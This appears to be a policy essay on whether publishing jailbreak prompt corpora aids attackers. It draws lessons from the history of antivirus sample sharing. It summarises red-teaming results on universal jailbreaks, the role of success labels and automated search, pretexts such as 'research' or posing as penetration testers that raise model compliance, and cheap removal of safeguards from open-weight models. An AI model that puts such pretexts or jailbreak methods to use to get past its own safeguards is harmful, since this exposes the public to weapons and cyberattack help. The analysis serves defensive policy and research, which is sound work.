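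Defences with public code that are easy to attack would help adaptive testers more than another collection of old prompts. Nasr and colleagues took plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and generated the attacks themselves. They ask developers to publish the code for their defences and make it easy for others to run attacks against them. However, testers would then need attack-generating code rather than prompts, and that code may be more dangerous to publish.

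Warning defenders about a weakness requires publishing the least of a corpus. Young's readers learn, without seeing the templates, that the guard models taken together misjudged 96.8% of attacks presented as business requests, and that NVIDIA's guard model sometimes wrote a full reply instead of a verdict, in 13.6% of its responses. A customer can act on the second finding immediately by discarding any output from that model that isn't a verdict. A customer that wants to know whether its own chatbot is vulnerable will need a few prompts to try, and the supplier can send those privately.

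## How much does an open corpus help attackers?

An attacker who copies a jailbreak from a public corpus and uses it to get a model to write ransomware has misused the corpus, but if they could have written their own jailbreak in an afternoon, the corpus only saved them a few hours of work.

How much a corpus helps attackers beyond what they could already do depends on how long its prompts keep working, how many of its users would not have found a working prompt alone, and what the unlocked model adds to their other tools. Suppose someone posts a prompt that gets the ginger-biscuit recipe out of Crumb, a bakery's assistant, and the bakery blocks it after six days. By then 200 people have used it, 150 of whom would have got the recipe out of Crumb anyway. The post has therefore helped only the other 50, and they gain little if a rival bakery's unguarded assistant gives out a recipe that is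 nearly as good.

Fifty people is a small number when the subject is biscuits, but if it were a weapon that could kill thousands, one capable person among the 50 would be enough to make publication a serious mistake.

### How long a published prompt keeps working

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and a popular public prompt is easy to find. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, reasoned similarly when they tested leading models for FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave runs. They mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying prompts word for word, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions that were widely circulated. Their expectation deserves some weight because they break models professionally, but it isn't a measurement of how long the old prompts lasted.

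In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat analysts described the jailbreak attempts they had seen as basic and based on public prompts. In one case highlighted by Fortune (2025), a group tried several such prompts on Gemini to get code for flooding a website with traffic, and Google said its safeguards restricted the content. Eighteen months later, Timm and colleagues got through a newer Gemini many times using adapted techniques. The two cases differ too much for a fair comparison, but they are what one would expect if exact copies of prompts stop working sooner than the ideas behind them.

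How much sooner is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of the well-known methods it lists, while people keep finding new ones. This describes one point in time and doesn't show how long any particular prompt keeps working.

A new model version can stop jailbreaks from working in one field but not in others. Timm and colleagues tried the same 500 expert-designed jailbreaks on two versions of Grok. Ten were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields tested, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable or more so. An attacker with a stock of Grok jailbreaks would have lost the universal ones for biological weapons when the model changed, but probably kept many of the rest.

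A prompt can also keep working on other systems after the large developers have blocked it. A small firm's chatbot may remain vulnerable for months because nobody at the firm follows new jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can't force a fix onto copies that people have already downloaded.

### Do attackers copy public prompts?

Google's 2025 report is the clearest evidence that malicious users do copy public jailbreaks, and in the case Fortune described, copying failed. More recent cases mostly involve attackers who made up a simple pretext. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a matching scenario to get help finding flaws in routers and other devices. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, recounts how a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal hundreds of millions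 of Mexican government records. The hackers posed as penetration testers, people companies hire to break into their systems. Investigators considered the hackers relatively unskilled, yet they apparently had no trouble inventing this story.

Attackers will use a public collection when it saves them work. Google saw some attackers experimenting with a GitHub project built on more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. The project feeds these cases to an AI model to make it better at finding flaws. This weakens the argument that capable attackers have no use for other people's files, though the project is not a jailbreak corpus.

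Threat reports probably understate how often attackers succeed with copied prompts. A company sees only the misuse of its own service that it detects, and it has more reason to publicise an attack it blocked than one it missed. An attacker whose copied prompt worked, and who then behaved discreetly, may never appear in a report. Analysts may also fail to recognise a copied prompt if the attacker has reworded it.

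Criminals do exchange jailbreaks. Neves reports that they frequently share methods and tools in online communities, and that users of the message board 4chan swap guides for getting around safeguards to make fake sexual images of real people. The security firm Flashpoint found that discussions of malicious AI use rose 1,500% between November and December 2025. That figure covers a single month and includes discussion of every kind of misuse, so it doesn't measure how many people obtained a jailbreak or got one to work.

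Public and criminal supplies of jailbreak prompts are hard to separate. *Blind Compliance* (2026) identifies hobbyists as among the main producers and distributors of these prompts, and criminals can read their posts as easily as anyone else. Some prompts on criminal forums may have started as hobbyist posts.

Other criminals buy access instead of prompts. A group known as Storm-2139 used exposed credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service, bypassed its safeguards, and sold the access with detailed instructions. In February 2026 Google described an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" of services, such as Xanthorox, sold in illicit marketplaces. One seller who can use a corpus may therefore serve many customers who can't. On the other hand, customers may be paying because the free prompts often don't work, or they may be paying for convenience or anonymity.

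### How Boko Haram learned

The reports about Boko Haram come from Antonia Juelich's *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* (2026), published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described foreign jihadists who visited the group's camps with laptops and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session.

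Afterwards, when a chatbot refused a request, trained members could still ask the foreign trainers what to do, or move to another account. Both of the group's main factions had specialist AI units that passed answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools.

These people mostly did not find jailbreaks alone, so the case supports the idea that ready-made methods can bring in users who would otherwise have been stuck. But they got the methods from trainers, who may have learned them from public prompts, private contacts or experiment. A prompt file alone would not have given them accounts, equipment or someone to call when a prompt stopped working.

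This evidence rests on former members' memories. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) dates the latest use they described to mid-2025, before the current generation of safeguards. Interviewees described more powerful explosives and better-planned attacks, but Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

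### When jailbreaks are easy to find

Timm and colleagues found that combinations of simple, publicly available techniques yielded many universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced tester designed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the finding in their argument for better reporting.

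| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert designs | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

One more public prompt would save a capable attacker very little when attacking Grok or Gemini. The costs in the table assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's testing software, so a beginner would spend more. But someone who can build or obtain such software doesn't need a new corpus.

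Working universal jailbreaks are scarce for the other two models, so publishing one would help attackers much more. These models can still be jailbroken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies. But such jailbreaks can take many hours to find, and a public copy would spare every reader that work until the developer blocked it.

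An attacker who can't break one model may go to another. Juelich's interviewees named six services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich said of AI companies in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). A jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 adds almost nothing on a question that Grok 4.5 will answer well enough, but a great deal on one that only Fable 5 can answer.

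The gap between the random and expert columns suggests that success labels are among the layers of a corpus most useful to an attacker. On Grok, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both sets drew on the same pool of techniques, so the expert's advantage came largely from knowing which ones tended to work. Reliable success labels could give a beginner some of that knowledge. The public version of FAR.AI's report omits operational details of this kind, but established researchers, developers and government bodies can apply for the full version.

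Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities. Another ordinary corpus may now add little because so much is already public, so the finding doesn't show that past publication was harmless. Withholding a new corpus also wouldn't make the older material private again.

### What the unlocked model adds

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards is of little use if the answer is wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. In the earlier tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at hard science questions, which suggested that attackers who use jailbreaks might get poor advice.

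That protection seems to be disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. According to Timm and colleagues' summary, the loss of quality from jailbreaking vanishes as models become more capable. The best models, which have the most to offer an attacker, therefore seem to lose the least when jailbroken.

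An open corpus should be compared with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism tried to make this kind of comparison directly for model answers in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). It put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. For a baseline, it ran equivalent web searches and assembled what a competent person could have found in a similar time. It then graded how much further the model's answer went.

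About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond ordinary search, although the testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once. Without altering the technical content, they raised the share of requests that models answered from 17% to 42% by changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, which an attacker could think to do without a corpus.

Most of the 27 models were open-weight, so the average is a poor guide to the best-protected commercial services. It also combines subjects with very different results. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as avoiding detection. A jailbreak therefore helps an attacker more with explosives, where a plain request usually fails.

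### The open-weight alternative

Two of the models in that test were open-weight versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, and they answered 89% and 100% of the requests. People share such versions on the same public sites as the originals. *Guardrails Under Test* cites work in which less than $200 of extra training cut one large model's refusals to about 1%.

A jailbreak corpus has almost no value to an attacker who can run such a model, provided the model does the attacker's task well. The argument is weaker for the hardest tasks. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. An attacker who could jailbreak one of those American systems would gain capabilities that Kimi K3 lacks.

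The evaluators didn't need a jailbreak to get Kimi K3 to attempt the attack, because its safeguards didn't stop it. Its developer has since published the model's files, but with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), it is too large to run on home equipment. A criminal service could get around that by running a copy without safeguards for paying customers. Removing safeguards can make a model less capable, though, and the gap between open and closed models will change with each release. The open-weight argument is therefore strong for routine crime but incomplete for the rare tasks that only the best closed models can do.

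### Two readings of the same evidence

The public argument has been sharpest over prompt injection. The security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued in 2025 that testers who post libraries of attack prompts endanger their clients. In Cox's view, blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly unlimited number of variations, and a published prompt gives an attacker a starting point.

Miessler (2025) replied in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* that serious attackers had long known how to build programs that combine and vary prompts automatically, and that current AI models can write such a program from a single request. On this view, capable attackers learn nothing new from the collections, while defenders benefit from seeing how attacks work.

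Both writers mostly assert their claims about attackers without giving evidence. Miessler had an AI system research whether publishing offensive tools helps defenders more than attackers, and described the results as mixed but leaning toward defenders. Neither writer counted how many attackers start from published prompts or how many write their own.

FAR.AI's tests give each side some evidence. They show that an automated search can be cheap, as Miessler argued, at least for professionals attacking a weakly protected model. The testers also built their attacks from public material, which shows that it can supply starting points for new ones, as Cox argued. Peng and colleagues generated many variants of one example for training, and an attacker could use the same method to look for a variant that gets through. Virus writers also made new variants from published code.

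Miessler is probably right about states and well-organised criminals, who can afford skilled people and would lose only some time if public corpora disappeared. Cox's worry applies better to someone who wants to do harm and can follow instructions, but can't get past a strong safeguard unaided. The Mexican case suggests that even this person can manage without a corpus when a simple pretext is enough. A simple pretext usually won't work against a well-protected model, but a fresh, labelled collection could get this person past its safeguards. The number of such people is the least certain part of the calculation.

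### How to measure it

A randomised trial could test whether a corpus helps people who lack the skill to write their own jailbreaks. Researchers would give a model harmless secrets, such as invented recipes, and protect them with the kind of safeguards that companies use for weapons questions. Every participant would have access to this model, a search engine and an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. One group would get nothing else, another a prose description of known tactics, and a third the full corpus with its labels.

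The researchers would then compare how many people in each group obtained the secrets, how long they took and how accurate their answers were. If the corpus group did far better than the group with nothing extra, the corpus would have substantially helped attackers. If it did no better than the group with the description, withholding the full prompts would achieve little once the tactics were public. Because the invented secrets would have to be absent from the web and the open-weight model, the trial could measure how much a corpus helps people get past safeguards, but not how much a real weapons answer would add to other sources. Measuring that would require a separate comparison like the one Tech Against Terrorism made.

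The lifetime of a prompt is easier to measure. Researchers could run each published prompt against several models every day from the date of publication, and do the same with similar prompts they had kept private. They would need the private set because a routine model update can break a prompt the developer has never seen. If the published prompts stopped working much earlier than the private ones, publication probably led to the fixes.

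Only developers can count how many people use a published jailbreak. They could search their logs from before and after the release date for the prompt and close variants of it, including in conversations that their monitoring missed at the time. Use before the release would show that some people already had the jailbreak. A jump in use afterwards among accounts whose earlier attempts had all been refused would be good evidence that the corpus had helped people who couldn't jailbreak the model on their own.

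## How did antivirus researchers decide who could have virus samples?

In the early 1990s, antivirus researchers decided person by person who could have virus samples, and sent them almost only to people they knew and trusted. The best-known circle was CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, which began with fewer than ten members on 10 December 1990 and had nearly thirty by August 1994.

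### A club of individuals

Fridrik Skulason, one of the founders, wrote in *CARO* (1994) that the group had no fees, charter or legal registration, and that its members met to drink beer, eat Chinese food and swap viruses. They joined as individuals, even if they worked for antivirus companies. A member who changed jobs would almost certainly stay in the group, and the old employer had no right to name a replacement. Members therefore dealt with people whose conduct they had seen for themselves, whichever companies those people worked for. Some marketing departments disliked the arrangement because their technical staff were drinking with competitors.

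CARO invited some new members, while others applied. Existing members voted on each candidate, and any one of them could veto an application. A certain percentage also had to vote in favour, so applicants whom few members knew generally failed because too many people abstained. CARO refused known virus authors, people who distributed viruses without restriction and people who encouraged virus writing. It also refused anyone who only wanted to collect viruses. Even a harmless collector would be one more person who could leak the samples, with no defensive work to justify the risk.

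At meetings, one member would bring a portable server and the others would connect their laptops to it. Everyone uploaded their recent viruses and downloaded the rest. Most members kept their own collections, so there was no central "CARO collection" to steal, although computer magazines sometimes asked for access to it and a few people claimed to have obtained it. The members' collections overlapped a good deal, however, so a thief who wanted most of the material had many places to try.

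Vesselin Bontchev, whose virus collection Skulason thought was probably the best, sent viruses almost exclusively to CARO members. In 1999, Bontchev wrote in *The WildList* that the rare exceptions were people with a demonstrable need, such as a developer whose product had a bug that the virus exposed.

### From friendship to contracts

A recipient could also pass samples on. David Harley of the antivirus company ESET explained the usual terms on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, in 2008. A tester who received samples from a company could share them only on terms the company accepted. If the tester gave them to someone the company didn't trust, the company would stop supplying the tester, which would also end the third person's supply. Some firms put such terms in contracts, and others relied on an informal understanding.

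The threat of losing future samples works well on a developer who needs new ones every month, but it does little to restrain someone who needs only one file, as may be true of a person downloading a jailbreak corpus.

Companies gradually added more regular exchanges. *Show me the Virrii!* (Nicob, 2004), a post to a security mailing list, reported that companies by then had a system called REVS (Rapid Exchange of Virus Samples), while individual researchers still swapped viruses every day without prior arrangement. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) described a network of trusted parties that shared collections monthly. Each collection contained the non-confidential samples received during the previous month and was usually ready within a week of the month's end. Some companies had already moved to weekly or daily updates.

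### An impostor in 1999

In 1999, Sarah Gordon, a researcher at IBM, received an email asking for quite a few viruses. It appeared to come from Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish antivirus company Data Fellows. Gordon (1999) explained in *Virus Writers* that the request seemed unlikely because Hypponen was a CARO member, so she looked at the message more closely. A reply would have gone to datafellowes.com, with an extra "e", instead of the company's real domain. Several other prominent researchers received similar requests. Gordon didn't know who had sent them, and the police were investigating.

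Virus writers had posed as researchers before. Some had set up bulletin boards disguised as research facilities, and in the mid-1990s others had impersonated the antivirus researcher Frans Veldman by email.

Gordon first became suspicious because of knowing who Hypponen was, and the address then confirmed the suspicion. Somebody processing access requests from strangers would have had only the address as a clue. But a busy researcher who pressed "reply" without noticing these clues would have sent the viruses to the impostor. Phoning Hypponen, or writing to an address already on file, would have been a more reliable check.

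### The Calgary course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses. IT World Canada reported that sixteen fourth-year students were expected to enrol. The teacher, John Aycock, argued that people who build defences need to know how malicious software works and how its creators think. Jan Hruska, chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, responded that the company had no use for virus writers as employees. His colleague Graham Cluley told Times Higher Education that the world already had 80,000 viruses and didn't need more escaping from universities.

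The most detailed objections came from AVIEN, a network of security staff at large organisations, and its sister group AVIEWS, which also admitted antivirus companies. In a statement published in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, they warned that an escaped virus would disgrace the university and that the course would make virus writing look respectable. They suggested that students instead dissect existing viruses and capture live ones on an isolated network. Students would still have had access to working viruses, so the groups objected mainly to creating new ones.

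The university replied that anyone who understands viruses well enough to stop them also understands them well enough to write them. AVIEN answered, in Help Net Security's *Virus Writing Serves No Educational Purpose*, that its members had fought viruses for years without writing any. The two claims are compatible, because a person can have the skill to write a virus without using it. Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, drew this distinction and concluded that defenders need to know how to write viruses but don't need to practice writing them.

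Calgary went ahead, with five kinds of safeguard that Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, described in detail:

| Safeguard | What the university did |
|---|---|
| Legal | Taught computer-crime law and made students sign an agreement that its lawyers had written |
| Ethical | Spent about a tenth of the course on ethics before anyone entered the laboratory |
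| Social | Put students in pairs, with machines that worked only when both had logged in, and held both responsible |
| Behavioural | Banned phones and disks beyond a line on the floor, and banned work on the code outside the room |
| Technical | Cut all network connections to the outside, padlocked the machines and ran student code inside a simulated computer |

Students also had to build a safety mechanism into each virus to keep it from running outside the laboratory machines or after December 2003. Aycock and Barker thought technical measures alone would be inadequate, since locking the laboratory can't stop a student from writing a virus at home. The pairing rule meant that a student who wanted to misuse the laboratory would need an accomplice. An outside firm assessed the risks, and several experts, including Gordon, reviewed the plans.

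However, the university had no dependable way to warn antivirus companies if a virus escaped. Aycock and Barker would have tried, but they couldn't be sure of reaching the right people quickly. The industry could have provided an emergency contact with very little effort, even while opposing the course.

More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against virus writing as a teaching method. Five years after the course began, Ford and Allen saw no sign that the classes or any of the students had caused immediate damage. This is mildly reassuring, but the classes were small and it can be hard to tell who wrote a virus. The lack of visible damage also doesn't show that the students needed to write viruses. Ford and Allen taught their own malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology with harmless programs that demonstrated individual techniques, and reported good exam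 results and no incidents. They thought the excitement of writing a virus might help some students learn, but knew of no study that had measured the effect.

Calgary's admission rules may be more useful to AI researchers than the argument over teaching. For a later course on spam and spyware, undergraduates needed a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4 and had to write a one-page essay on why they were applying, which a committee assessed. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* adds that nobody could sit in on the lectures and that the instructor checked the identity of everyone who attended. A good student could meet these requirements without knowing anyone, whereas CARO would probably have rejected an applicant its members didn't know. The industry reacted more warmly to this course, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*,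 and the head of one security company said it would prefer to hire engineers who already understood spam.

### A harmless file that scanners agree to detect

Members of the public often asked antivirus researchers for viruses to test their own antivirus software. In the early 1990s, CARO members created a safe alternative, which EICAR, a European antivirus research organisation, published. The EICAR test file is a program of 68 ordinary characters that prints a line identifying itself as a test file. Antivirus companies agreed to have their scanners detect it as if it were a virus. Because it was so short, a helpdesk worker could dictate it over the telephone to a customer who wanted to test a scanner.

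The file shows that a scanner is switched on, but almost nothing about how well the scanner detects real viruses. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010), in *Test Files and Product Evaluation*, would have preferred to call it an "installation check file", because testers kept using it for the wrong purpose. One experimenter changed three letters in the message and found that six of nine scanners no longer detected the file. The scanners were correctly following the specification, which called for an exact match, but the experimenter took the result as evidence of poor technology.

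Even EICAR's harmless test file needed careful rules. The original definition covered any file that began with its 68 characters, so many scanners mistook a worm that began with them for the test file. In 2003 EICAR changed the definition to allow only spaces and similar blank characters after the original text, up to a total of 128 characters.

AI companies could agree on a similar harmless prompt that every safeguard classifier would block. A customer could use it to check that a newly installed classifier was receiving prompts, but not to measure the classifier's resistance to jailbreaks.

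### The WildList

Only a small fraction of known viruses were infecting people's computers. Gordon puts the number at 71 of about 3,200 in October 1993 and roughly 150 of 30,000 in May 1999. The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList to identify the viruses in circulation. Volunteers, many of them at antivirus companies, reported viruses that customers had encountered and sent samples as proof. A virus went on the main part of the list once two volunteers had reported it.

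The WildList contained only virus names, so its organisers could publish it without giving anyone a virus. Antivirus companies used it to see which threats were most urgent, and testers used it to choose which viruses to include in their tests. The testers still needed samples, but the WildList Organization, which took over from Wells, supplied its collection only to a small group it already trusted.

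Bontchev, who was also a WildList reporter, found serious gaps in the data. Customers mostly contacted their antivirus company when its product failed, so a common virus that products removed easily could vanish from the reports. Alan Solomon, another antivirus developer, demonstrated this with a virus called Cascade, which some people thought was extinct. Solomon released a version of his software that deliberately couldn't remove it, and reports came pouring in. (His customers might have preferred a different experiment.)

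Requiring a sample with each report made the list more reliable but excluded much evidence. One virus sent a file to Bontchev's employer whenever it copied itself under certain conditions. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, which suggested infections on tens of thousands of machines, but it received only two reports with samples attached.

The list was also slow to change. New viruses took at least a month to appear on it, and the organisers relied on reporters to remember which old ones they had *not* seen in the past eight months. As a result, until shortly before Bontchev wrote, most entries stayed on indefinitely. Certification bodies nevertheless awarded logos to products that detected every virus on the main list, and buyers could easily take the logos as proof of quality. Bontchev argued that failing the test showed a product was bad, but passing showed only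 that it was worth considering.

Marx and Dessmann found that the situation had worsened by 2007. The list was usually 40 to 70 days out of date when it appeared, and some certifiers waited another three months before using it. Only 11 of its 84 reporters had submitted anything for the May issue. An average of 13 viruses a month had been added to the list since 1995, while AV-Test, the German testing company where Marx and Dessmann worked, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month.

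The last comparison exaggerates the problem, since many of those files were slight variants of one another, and plenty may never have infected a customer. A more serious weakness was that the list covered only programs that copied themselves. Trojan horses don't, and by one company's count they were 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007. A product could therefore get a perfect score without detecting the programs that were stealing people's banking passwords. *Call of the WildList* notes that some companies later withdrew from tests that relied heavily on the list. The list has since closed, and AMTSO, the antivirus industry's testing-standards body, has introduced a sample exchange called the ThreatList to replace it.

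### Was the circle too closed?

Skulason conceded there might be "a grain of truth" in the charge that CARO was elitist, but thought its strict admission rules had kept it working. Its members exchanged live viruses, so they had good reason to refuse strangers. But people outside the group also had legitimate uses for samples, and refusing them had drawbacks.

George Ledin, who taught a virus-writing class at Sonoma State University in California, called it arrogant for antivirus companies to keep their work to themselves and wanted academics to have access to it, according to InternetNews' *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class*. Randy Abrams of ESET answered, in Datamation's *Malware How-tos Part of Computer Science Class*, that trade secrets gave companies their competitive edge. This is a reasonable defence of keeping a scanner's design private, but it has nothing to do with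 preventing infections. If a company also refuses to share samples, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or its own market.

Harley denied that competition was the reason for refusing samples to developers of free antivirus software. He wrote that these developers could earn trust by proving that they were honest and competent. But newcomers had to prove this to established companies, and they needed samples to become competent.

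Independent testers also had trouble getting samples. Harley, Myers and Willems accept that testers outside the circle had always struggled, and that access became harder as testing moved from scanning stored files to running live malware. eWeek reported that in 2006 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had consultants create 5,500 new viruses, so it didn't need other people's collections. Many antivirus specialists were appalled. According to a 2017 conference paper, *The (testing) world turned upside down*, critics attacked the method but did not accuse the testers of deliberate deception. The test added thousands of viruses to the world's supply, which the industry had already objected to at Calgary.

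The closed system also made antivirus companies' claims hard to check. Marx and Dessmann estimated that only 10 to 15% of the WildList's reporters were independent experts or users of antivirus software. Most of the others worked for companies whose products were tested against the list, and the list's owner sold certifications to those companies. Marx and Dessmann acknowledged that they had no proof anyone had left out an inconvenient virus, but outsiders without the samples couldn't rule it out. ICSA, one of the certifiers, also tested products on a second set of viruses that it didn't disclose. Bontchev complained that outsiders couldn't tell how many viruses were in that set or why ICSA had chosen them. According to the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, some antivirus companies didn't receive the WildList's own samples, which gave the others an advantage in the test.

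The conflict of interest AV-Test described was real, although AV-Test sold testing services and could gain from discrediting a rival standard. Giving a few independent testers full access would have reduced the problem without making any virus public.

As another partial remedy, Bontchev proposed that testers who already had a collection could send it to the WildList Organization, which would check it against its list and report any wrong or missing viruses but not supply replacements. This would make different testers' results easier to compare without giving viruses to anyone new. The keepers of a private jailbreak corpus could check other researchers' test sets in much the same way.

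The proposal left newcomers to find viruses themselves, and the easiest places to look were public virus exchange sites. In the late 1990s, someone at a large American company got a recent Russian virus from such a site to test antivirus products, then accidentally released it. None of the company's antivirus products recognised the virus, and it infected 3,500 workstations.

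## What happened when virus code was open to anyone?

By early 1991, anyone with a modem could get about 300 computer viruses from a student's home in Sofia. The student ran a bulletin board called Virus eXchange, a computer that people dialled to swap files and messages. Callers could download its antivirus programs freely, but to get the viruses they had to upload one that the board didn't have. The student asked no questions and didn't check identities, so users could give false names, such as "George Bush" from New York and "Saddam Hussein" from Baghdad.

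CARO turned away people who only wanted to collect viruses. The Sofia board gave these collectors a reason to write viruses, because a competent programmer could write a new one more easily than find one the board didn't already have. Bontchev, who was then following Bulgaria's virus writers, knew of a programmer who wrote two viruses partly to get access to the board.

The board also seems to have helped viruses spread. Someone uploaded DataLock, a virus from California, and a few weeks later it was infecting computers at the Technical University of Sofia. Bontchev thought a user had probably downloaded it and released it for fun. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because DataLock could also have arrived on pirated software. Bulgarians copied such software constantly, and the first foreign viruses had probably reached the country that way before the board existed.

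### Live viruses and source code

Bontchev worried less about the live viruses than about the source code, because antivirus programs could already detect viruses that researchers knew about. The board offered readable code for more than thirty viruses. Someone with the code could change a virus enough to get past a scanner's signature, then rebuild it.

In 1991 Bontchev looked at four viruses whose source code was already public: Vienna, Jerusalem, Cascade and Amstrad. Together they had more than a hundred variants, about 20% of all known viruses.

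Publication probably caused only some of these variants. Three of the four viruses were among the earliest and simplest, and beginners would probably have copied them anyway. Brain and Stoned also had many variants, which Bontchev explained in the same way. People could also make variants without published code. When Vienna reached Bulgaria, programmers took a live copy apart and rebuilt it, in one case shrinking it from 648 bytes to 348. Publishing the source code saved skilled people that work and let less skilled people make variants they couldn't have made alone.

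Published code didn't always attract imitators. The Old Yankee virus's writer gave away its source code, and for some time hardly anyone modified it. The Murphy virus, whose code was on the Sofia board, had more influence. Bontchev identified five newer viruses whose author had obviously seen Murphy's source code, and noted that an Italian virus writer was among the board's users.

Bontchev nevertheless ranked easy access to information as the least important reason Bulgaria produced so many viruses. The country had many skilled young programmers with little work, widespread software piracy and no law against writing viruses. People who had decided to write a virus could usually work out how, and original Bulgarian viruses outnumbered variants of existing ones.

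This is compatible with the concern about source code. Inventive virus writers didn't need the code, but it let imitators produce variants that antivirus companies had to deal with. Bontchev expected thousands of new variants in less than a year. Growth was probably slower, since Gordon put the total of known viruses at about 3,200 in October 1993.

### A virus library at the US Treasury

The American government ran a smaller collection. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Allowed Computer Users Access to Virus Codes* that a Treasury bulletin board called AIS had offered virus source code for more than a year, until May 1993. At least 1,000 people had called the board, which also held hundreds of hacking tools, such as programs for guessing passwords.

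AIS began as a service for security managers at the Bureau of the Public Debt. Its staff told Computer underground Digest (1993), an electronic newsletter, that they hadn't published the phone number, but other people in computer security gradually learned of it. The staff posted a hacker's article about breaking into a type of system the bureau used. The hacker then contacted them through the board and, when asked, supplied the tools the article described.

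Kim Clancy, who ran the board, argued that people can't secure a system until they understand how others break into it. Users added that removing the files would achieve little. Frank Tirado, a government security analyst, said AIS had at most about 40 virus source files, while his own collection contained several hundred, none of them from AIS. Another user pointed out that any bookshop could order a manual on writing viruses.

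Paul Ferguson, the consultant whose anonymous complaint started the controversy, agreed that the files were easy to find. In a later issue of Computer underground Digest, he counted at least 25 other boards in the United States and Canada that carried such material. But he objected to the government using taxpayers' money to distribute it, and thought his complaint was justified if even one modified virus had spread because of AIS.

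Gordon, who had studied virus exchange boards for more than a year, was more concerned about the example AIS set. Virus writers had told Gordon that sharing viruses must be acceptable if the US government did it. The existence of 25 other boards doesn't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on the files being scarce.

Nobody could establish whether AIS had caused any damage. A Treasury spokesman said officials had little idea who had called or what they had copied. With a record of downloads, an investigator could have compared a new virus with the files its author had taken, but even a match would not have shown whether the author would have got the same code from another board. Tirado said that four other boards took over the AIS files after the Treasury removed them, so the removal probably had little effect on supply. Gordon's argument about the example AIS set was stronger,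 although nobody measured that effect either.

### The Zeus leak

The 2011 leak of the Zeus source code gave researchers better data. Zeus was a kit for building a botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls, and using it to steal from bank accounts. Several security firms predicted that free code would bring in new criminals. An article by Rashid (2011) was headlined *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*.

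*Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the leak increased attacks, using about 11,000 files of instructions that criminals had sent to infected computers between 2009 and early 2013. Each file listed the websites to target, and its encryption key showed which botnet it belonged to. The study found 1,334 botnets that were active only in the 28 months before the leak (48 a month) and 712 that were active only in the 22 months after it (33 a month). Criminals attacked about 600 web domains in an average month, and after the leak the monthly number did not exceed its earlier peak.

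These figures don't show that the leak reduced crime. The number of botnets only roughly indicates the number of attackers, since one person can run several. The researchers may also have missed new malware built from the leaked code if it no longer used Zeus's file format. Still, they found no sign of the predicted surge in four years of data.

One likely reason is that Zeus was already easy to get and use, so most people who wanted to use it didn't need the source code. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton found criminals sharing, selling, stealing and trading its configuration files on online forums, where some also offered Zeus by subscription.

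Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest that criminals were short of something else, such as money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. The security architect of one multinational bank told them that the bank no longer blocked fraudulent transfers right away. It followed each transfer until it had identified the mule, so that the criminals would run out of mules.

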